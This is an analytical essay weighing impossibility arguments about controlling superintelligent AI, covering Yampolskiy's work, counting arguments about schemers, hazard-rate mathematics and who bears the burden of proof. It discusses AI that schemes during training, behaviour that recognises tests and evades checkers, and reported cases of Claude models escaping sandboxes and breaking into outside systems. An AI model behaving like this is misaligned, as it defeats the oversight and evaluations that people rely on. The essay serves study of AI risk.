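In his 2020 paper, Yampolskiy deliberately considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps rewriting itself to become more capable. He asks whether people could be both safe from it and in control of it. He distinguishes four kinds of control using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to a rest stop.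 Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for orders and might stop at a gym because it has decided the passenger needs exercise.

He argues that none of these kinds of control guarantees both safety and control. A machine under explicit control cannot obey the order "Disobey!", since obeying it would mean disobeying. A machine under delegated control is not under human control at all, and the two kinds in between trade safety against control. The paradox proves rather little, because although no machine can carry out every possible order, a lift that ignores a self-contradictory one is still under its passengers' control in every way that matters to them.

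His first conclusion, that people can build "safer AI" but never AI that is 100% safe, is also modest. He then makes the more alarming claim that for existential risks there is "no such thing as partial safety". He makes the same point in the 2026 interview on The Great Simplification, using a comparison with perpetual motion. Developers would need a "perpetual safety machine" that never makes a mistake, however capable the AI becomes, however often it rewrites itself and whoever attacks it. He doubts that any complex software has this property.

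In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, from 2024, Fridman asks how likely superintelligence is to destroy civilisation within a hundred years. Yampolskiy says that developers may do a good job with the next few models, but that the systems will keep changing and "we don't get a second chance". He tells Info-Tech, an IT research firm, that companies are building AGI, superintelligence will soon follow, and nobody knows how to control it, so the chance of success is close to zero.

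Partial safety has value even when extinction is at stake. Cutting a 10% chance of extinction to 1% saves, on average, 720 million of 8 billion people. Yampolskiy accepts this at the end of his paper, writing that people can make AI safer in proportion to their efforts and that this is "a lot better than doing nothing". He can still argue that partial safety may not be enough to justify building a superintelligence, but whether it is enough depends on how much risk remains.

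His argument relies on four premises about that remaining risk:

- It persists, so that failure is only a matter of time.
- Most possible designs are unsafe, and the one that somebody builds first will resemble a random draw from them.
- Something favours the behaviour that safeguards miss.
- One failure is enough, because nobody can undo it.

### Others who argue from computability

Some papers go from impossibility to danger in far fewer steps. *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (2025) marks two well-known safety methods "Catastrophic": training a model to follow written principles, and having AI systems debate each other. It says this is because both require universal approximation, the ability of a family of networks to approximate any function in a very broad class as closely as desired. Such a family contains both harmful and harmless functions, so calling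 the methods catastrophic is justified only if there is reason to expect training to produce a harmful one.

Yao concludes that a "safety-critical AI system" is logically impossible, because engineers of safety-critical systems must list every way a system can fail. But aviation regulators already accept a small rate of catastrophic failure, so a complete list cannot be what makes an aircraft acceptable. One of Yao's own options is to go ahead and accept a risk that nobody can remove.

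Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum offer a more careful argument in an essay for a contest on AI risk. They reject the inference from Alfonseca and colleagues' theorem to particular systems, and point out that a parallel theorem about calculators has not stopped anyone from building reliable ones. Their own argument concerns deliberation:

1. No intelligent system can predict the result of its own deliberation with certainty before it deliberates.
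2. A method for predicting whether an AI is safe would have to be simpler than the AI, so a sufficiently intelligent AI could apply the method to itself.
3. The AI would then know the result of its deliberation in advance, which the first step rules out. So there is no such method.

But one can predict that an AI will be safe without predicting what it will decide. For example, anybody can predict that a chess program that can only output legal moves will make a legal move, without knowing which one. The argument works only for an AI whose deliberation could lead it to act either safely or unsafely. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also concede that the argument doesn't rule out probabilistic predictions, since people regularly predict their own choices with fair confidence. They add that such predictions would need reliable error margins, which nobody yet has for systems of this kind.

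They then ask what should happen if AGI is "inherently unsafe". They count a system as unsafe if nobody knew before deployment that it was harmless, even if it turns out to be. "Unsafe" then describes what people know, and "inherently unsafe" means roughly that nobody can establish safety beforehand. They decline to give a probability of catastrophe, but they say their argument makes one more likely. Raising the estimate can be reasonable for someone who had been counting on alignment research. Suppose a person puts the risk at 20% without alignment research and at 5% with it. Learning that the research cannot work should move that person back to 20%, but the 20% estimate itself has to be justified on other grounds.

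Readers noticed the ambiguity in Kuhn's shorter version, *Taming the Fire of Intelligence*. One asked whether he meant that nobody can guarantee AGI is safe, or that AGI is guaranteed to be destructive. Kuhn replied that nothing in his argument shows that AGI is guaranteed to be destructive. He simply thinks that ignorance makes caution rational.

Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* draws a much calmer conclusion from the same theorems. It uses Gödel's theorem, the halting problem and much of Yampolskiy's work to argue that complete control of superintelligence is impossible, then recommends monitoring, human oversight and other risk management with "a small but non-zero error rate". Whether that error rate is achievable and low enough depends on the four premises.

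### Does the risk persist?

Yampolskiy proposes as a law of security that every security system eventually fails: "If your security system has not failed, just wait longer." No record without failures could refute this, because a system that has lasted a thousand years may still fail later. But the condition under which the law is true can be stated exactly.

The hazard rate is the chance that a system first fails in a given period, if it has not failed before. Write $h_t$ for the hazard rate in year $t$. The chance that the system never fails is

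$$P(\text{never fails}) = (1-h_1)(1-h_2)(1-h_3)\cdots = \prod_{t=1}^{\infty}(1-h_t).$$

If every rate is below 1, this product is positive exactly when the rates have a finite sum. Since $1-h \le e^{-h}$, the chance of surviving $T$ years is at most $e^{-(h_1+\dots+h_T)}$, which shrinks to zero if the sum grows without limit. Now suppose the sum is finite. Then from some year onwards, the remaining rates add up to less than one half. The chance of failing in any of those years is at most their sum, so the system survives all of them with probability above one half. The chance of surviving the earlier years is also positive, because every rate is below 1, so the whole product is positive.

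| Hazard rate | Chance of failure within a century | Chance of ever failing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 63% | 100% |
| 1% at first, doubling every year until it reaches 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% divided by the number of the year (1%, 0.5%, 0.33% and so on) | 5% | 100% |
| 1% at first, halving every year | 2% | 2% |
| One in a billion every year | one in 10 million | 100% |

Even if a system is certain to fail eventually, we can infer very little about when. In the third row the rates have an infinite sum, so the system is bound to fail, but the chance of failure reaches one half only after about $10^{30}$ years. An operator who plans to retire the system after 20 years needs to know only the first 20 rates.

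The comparison with perpetual motion would hold only if some law made the yearly hazard rates of every possible design sum to infinity. Conservation of energy rules out every perpetual motion machine, whatever its design, but nobody knows of a comparable law for AI failures, and undecidability theorems don't supply one. For example, if ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove the safety of a program that searches for a contradiction in ZFC and fails only if it finds one, even though that program's hazard rate is zero in every year.

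In physical machines, by contrast, any chip may fail in any year, but the sum of the yearly risks can still be finite if operators keep adding protection. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, calculated how many backups something needs to have a chance of lasting forever. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of being lost in a given year, independently of the others, and the owner replaces lost copies as long as one survives. The owner keeps one copy for years 1 to 9, two for years 10 to 99, three for years 100 to 999, and so on. The yearly risk of losing everything is then 1% for the first 9 years, 0.01% for the next 90, and one in a million for the next 900. These periods add 9%, 0.9% and 0.09% to the sum, which comes to 10% when all later periods are included. By year one million, the owner needs seven copies.

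The weakest part of this argument is its assumption that copies fail independently. Sandberg and Armstrong expect that common-mode risks, which strike every copy at once, would dominate in practice. If the yearly chance of such a disaster never falls towards zero, extra copies cannot prevent eventual loss. Layers of AI safeguards have the same problem, for example when several monitors are copies of one model and share its blind spots.

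A self-modifying AI might add new risk each time it rewrites itself. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky on one way to prove impossibility here, which is to show that an AI cannot modify itself with "bounded low cumulative failure probability over many rounds of self-modification". Meeting that condition is nearly the same as keeping the sum of yearly risks finite, except that the risks are counted per round and their sum must also be small. Nobody has proved that every design violates the condition.

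Haider comes closest to such a premise with Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent proof system cannot, in general, prove its own soundness. In Haider's example, an AI that acts only when it can prove the consequences will be good tries to build a more powerful successor, but it cannot prove that the successor's reasoning is reliable. *Survival Strategies* (2008), which treats survival as a problem of probability and computation, also links self-modification to the halting problem. These are obstacles to certifying a long line of successors, but they don't determine how often a successor will go wrong.

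The practical question is whether hazard rates rise or fall. Yampolskiy predicts that AI failures will become more frequent and more serious as AI becomes more capable. If an annual rate of 1% doubled every year, the cumulative chance of failure would pass one half in the sixth year. But newer Claude models broke out of Anthropic's weakened sandboxes about a twelfth as often as an older one. This was only one kind of test, and their 3% rate is still far too high for a system that must never fail. Repeating many such measurements over years, on tasks that resemble real use, could show which way the rates are moving.

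### Is the system that gets built a random draw?

CSER objected to the containment theorem on the grounds that engineers choose which programs to write. Yampolskiy grants that this is right in theory but expects it to fail in practice, and he estimates the odds from conference attendance. A top machine learning conference had more than 10,000 attendees, while a safety workshop there drew perhaps 100. He infers that about 1% of AI researchers care about safety, and generously assumes that they are ten times as productive as the rest. That gives them about a 9% chance of building the first AGI, and leaves a 91% chance that it will be "an arbitrary AI".

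Workshop attendance in 2020 is weak evidence about who will build the first AGI, especially as the leading developers now test their models for misalignment and try to train it out. The larger problem is that a team's system isn't "arbitrary", because even a team that doesn't specialise in safety chooses its data, its training method and which model to release. Even if the 91% were right, it would be the probability that a particular kind of team builds AGI first. To estimate the danger, one would also need to know what share of such teams' systems are unsafe.

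Yampolskiy fills this gap with a counting argument. He writes that the first AGI will be "essentially randomly drawn" from the designs that are easiest to make, and that safe designs are a tiny minority of an infinite number, so the chance of getting a safe one by luck is "infinitely small". In the general form given in *counting arguments in ai safety*, if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. If the premise were true, it would connect the claims, since a random draw from a mostly unsafe population is probably unsafe.

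The qualification about strong reasons is where the argument can fail. Let $s$ be the share of designs that are safe, and suppose that the developers' methods are $w$ times as likely to produce any given safe design as any given unsafe one. Then

$$P(\text{safe}) = \frac{sw}{sw + (1-s)}.$$

If one design in a million is safe and $w$ is 1, the chance of a safe system is one in a million. If $w$ is a million, the chance is about 50%, and if $w$ is 100 million, it is 99%. Values this large are ordinary. For example, nearly every possible setting of a language model's weights produces gibberish, but training reliably finds settings that produce fluent text. A reader of *Taming the Fire of Intelligence* made the point that nobody has formalised the claim that safe superintelligences are a vanishingly small share of all possible ones. The share would also depend on how one counts designs, just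 as the share of unsafe random programs depends on the programming language.

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith examines a narrower counting argument about whether training will produce a schemer, a model that behaves well during training to gain power later. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, such as making paperclips or staples, while a model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific one. The strict version of the argument assumes that training is equally likely to produce any model that performs well, and concludes that it will probably produce a schemer. Carlsmith gives more weight to a looser version, which concludes only that scheming deserves serious attention because so many of the possible models are schemers.

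Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning implies that trained networks should do no better than chance on new data, which rarely happens. Suppose a network has learned to sort a set of training pictures into cats and dogs. There are $2^{100}$ ways to label 100 new pictures, and only one is completely right. If we count every labelling equally, we should expect the network to get about half of the new pictures wrong. Trained networks do far better because training favours some solutions over others.

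Defenders can answer that researchers had to work out how to prevent such errors, and that nobody has yet done the same for scheming. Langosco and colleagues (2023) report an experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that partly supports both sides. They trained an AI on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI often ran past it to the end. Training had given the AI a goal closely related to fetching the coin, rather than a random one, but it was still not the intended goal.

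The dispute is therefore about what training favours, and experiments can settle parts of it. *unfalsifiable stories of doom* similarly calls for evidence from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that present methods will produce AIs with alien preferences that kill everyone as a side effect. It objects that they support this with an analogy to evolution instead. Rice's theorem supports neither side, because it covers all programs and gives no information about which ones training produces.

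### Does something favour what checkers miss?

Failure rates measured on ordinary programs can be badly misleading if some process pushes systems towards behaviour that checks miss. Such behaviour hardly ever arose by chance in Pérez-Acle's random sample, but selection can produce it without anyone intending it.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 systems, of which 100 are unsafe. A checker catches 99 of the unsafe ones and never rejects a safe one. If the developer discards those 99, 901 systems remain, of which one (0.11%) is unsafe. Suppose instead that the developer adjusts the 99 until they pass, and that this makes 66 of them safe but causes the other 33 to behave badly only in situations the checker doesn't test. Then 34 of the 1,000 systems (3.4%) are unsafe, a rate about thirty times as high, although every system has passed the same check.

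Competition can have a larger effect. Let the developer discard rejected systems, so that one in 901 of those that pass is unsafe, and then release whichever of 1,000 passing systems scores highest on some measure of performance. If unsafe systems always outscore safe ones, perhaps because they cut corners, the winner is unsafe whenever the 1,000 include at least one unsafe system. The chance of that is

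$$1 - \left(\frac{900}{901}\right)^{1000} \approx 67\%.$$

Yampolskiy expects this kind of pressure. He argues that friendliness restricts what an AI may do, so unfriendly designs will tend to be more capable and will win in the long run. He also points out that defenders must protect everything, because attackers need to find only one weakness. But he quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who describes an opposite pressure in which the whole industry "will be out of business" if one badly designed household robot cooks the family cat for dinner. Customers will punish only the failures they notice, so the market may reward concealing failures as well as preventing them.

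The software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised the official emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only during it. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency said the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides in normal driving. Test results from engines without such software would not have helped predict these cars' emissions on the road. People designed this software to deceive, but a training process that rewards passing a test could produce similar behaviour without anyone planning it.

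Another premise is that a strong enough search will find a program that the safety checker misjudges. The impossibility theorems show that such a program exists for any checker that always answers and always takes less time than running the program, but they don't show whether training, competition or an attacker will find it. A sound checker never approves a program that can cause the forbidden event, so a search could succeed against it only by finding some kind of harm that the definition of that event leaves out.

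Developers can look for selection directly by using some checks during training, keeping others back, and comparing the results. If systems break the rules much more often on the checks that were kept back, the rates from the checks used in training do not carry over to ordinary use.

### Is one failure final?

Repairable failures affect a risk estimate very differently from irreparable ones. If a system has a 1% chance of failing each year and its operators repair and restart it after each failure, they should expect about one failure in a century. If one failure in 100 is beyond repair, the chance of a permanent disaster is 0.01% a year, or about 1% over the century. If every failure is beyond repair, the chance over the century is about 63%.

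Yampolskiy thinks failures will be permanent because a superintelligence would be so much more powerful than people. He told The Great Simplification that nobody has created a safe human either, since an employee may steal data and a spouse may cheat. Societies survive this because people are roughly equal in intelligence and a group can restrain an individual. He expects no such balance with something "a million times smarter". He also warns that a superintelligence might escape during testing, before its developers have decided whether to release it.

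His 2020 paper is less absolute. He writes that "Loss of control to AI doesn't necessarily mean existential risk", only that people are no longer in charge. He suggests that people might be like babies, who don't control their parents but are much safer with them than without them. So even a permanent loss of control leads to extinction only if the AI acts in ways that people cannot survive, which is a further claim about its goals.

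People have recovered from the failures on record so far. The Claude models that broke into outside systems during tests did real damage, but Anthropic found the incidents and dealt with them. This is good evidence that some failures of present systems are reversible, but much weaker evidence about a system that can copy itself, hide and resist repair. To estimate how reversible a failure would be, we would want to know how quickly operators notice failures, whether they can still shut the system down afterwards, and what it can reach in the meantime. A proof that no algorithm can sort all programs into safe and unsafe doesn't provide any of this information.

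### Caution without a prediction of harm

It can be right to refuse a risk even if harm is unlikely. Suppose that building a system brings a benefit $B$ if all goes well and a loss $L$ if it causes a catastrophe, which has probability $p$. The expected gain is $(1-p)B - pL$, and this is negative when

$$p > \frac{B}{B+L}.$$

If the loss is a million times the benefit, a probability of loss above about one in a million is enough reason to refuse the risk. Yampolskiy describes this reasoning but sets it aside because he thinks the chance of misaligned AI is not small at all. It is still the stronger argument, because it holds even if the probability is far below 99%.

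The case for refusing to run a program requires a probability of harm above the threshold, and unprovability does not guarantee one. ZFC cannot prove the coin-toss program safe, but the chance that it is unsafe is below one in a billion. Even if the loss were a million times the benefit, the expected loss from running the program would be less than a thousandth of the benefit, so refusing to run it would be a mistake.

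For superintelligence, however, a missing proof does affect the decision. To put the risk of catastrophe below one in a million, a developer would have to be more than 99.9999% sure that none will follow, and nobody is that sure of an argument about a machine that hasn't been built. A proof, together with a trusted model of the world, would be one way to reach that confidence, and without it the developer has to find another. The case for caution is therefore strong even for someone who thinks catastrophe is very unlikely.

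Refusing to build a system can also carry risk. If a system has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing extinction but would remove a 1 in 50,000 risk from some other source, such as an engineered disease, building it lowers the total risk. Yampolskiy answers that narrow systems, each trained for one job such as predicting how proteins fold, could provide most of the benefits. If he is right, a ban on general superintelligence gives up little. A single company's refusal may also hardly change the total risk if its rivals go ahead anyway. Yampolskiy agrees that everyone would have to stop at the same time, and calls for a permanent ban that the United States and China would both enforce.

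### Who bears the burden of proof

Yampolskiy writes that the burden of proof lies with those who say that control is possible, and that the absence of a proof "speaks loudly" about the dangers of superhuman AI. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum place the burden on anyone who wants to deploy a system that might amount to AGI. A burden of proof determines what should happen when the evidence is inconclusive, but it is not itself evidence. A missing proof can therefore oblige a developer to wait even where it is no evidence of danger, just as a court can acquit for lack of proof without finding that the defendant is innocent.

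The main objection to demanding proof of safety before deployment is that it would forbid most technology. Yampolskiy himself quotes the engineer Michael Rodd as writing that "nothing human-made has ever been shown to be incapable of failing". If such proof were required, nobody could have opened a bridge, sold a vaccine or flown an aircraft. A ban couldn't meet the requirement either, since nobody can prove that doing without a technology is safe.

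One answer is to keep the burden on the developer but ask only for evidence that catastrophic failures are rare enough, as aviation regulators do. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly ask for probabilistic predictions with proven error margins. A system could meet a requirement about rates of harm even if its safety claim had no proof.

The other is to demand proof only where one failure could be both worldwide and permanent. This would exempt bridges, vaccines and the narrow AI tools that Yampolskiy wants to keep. But somebody has to decide which research the rule covers, a problem that Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call the demarcation challenge and doubt has a simple solution. They also expect enforcement to be burdensome. If a personal computer in 2035 is as powerful as a supercomputer was when they wrote, governments might have to limit what people can buy, monitor what they run,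 or build restrictions into the hardware. They find none of these options appealing, and whether the restrictions are justified depends on how much harm they would prevent.
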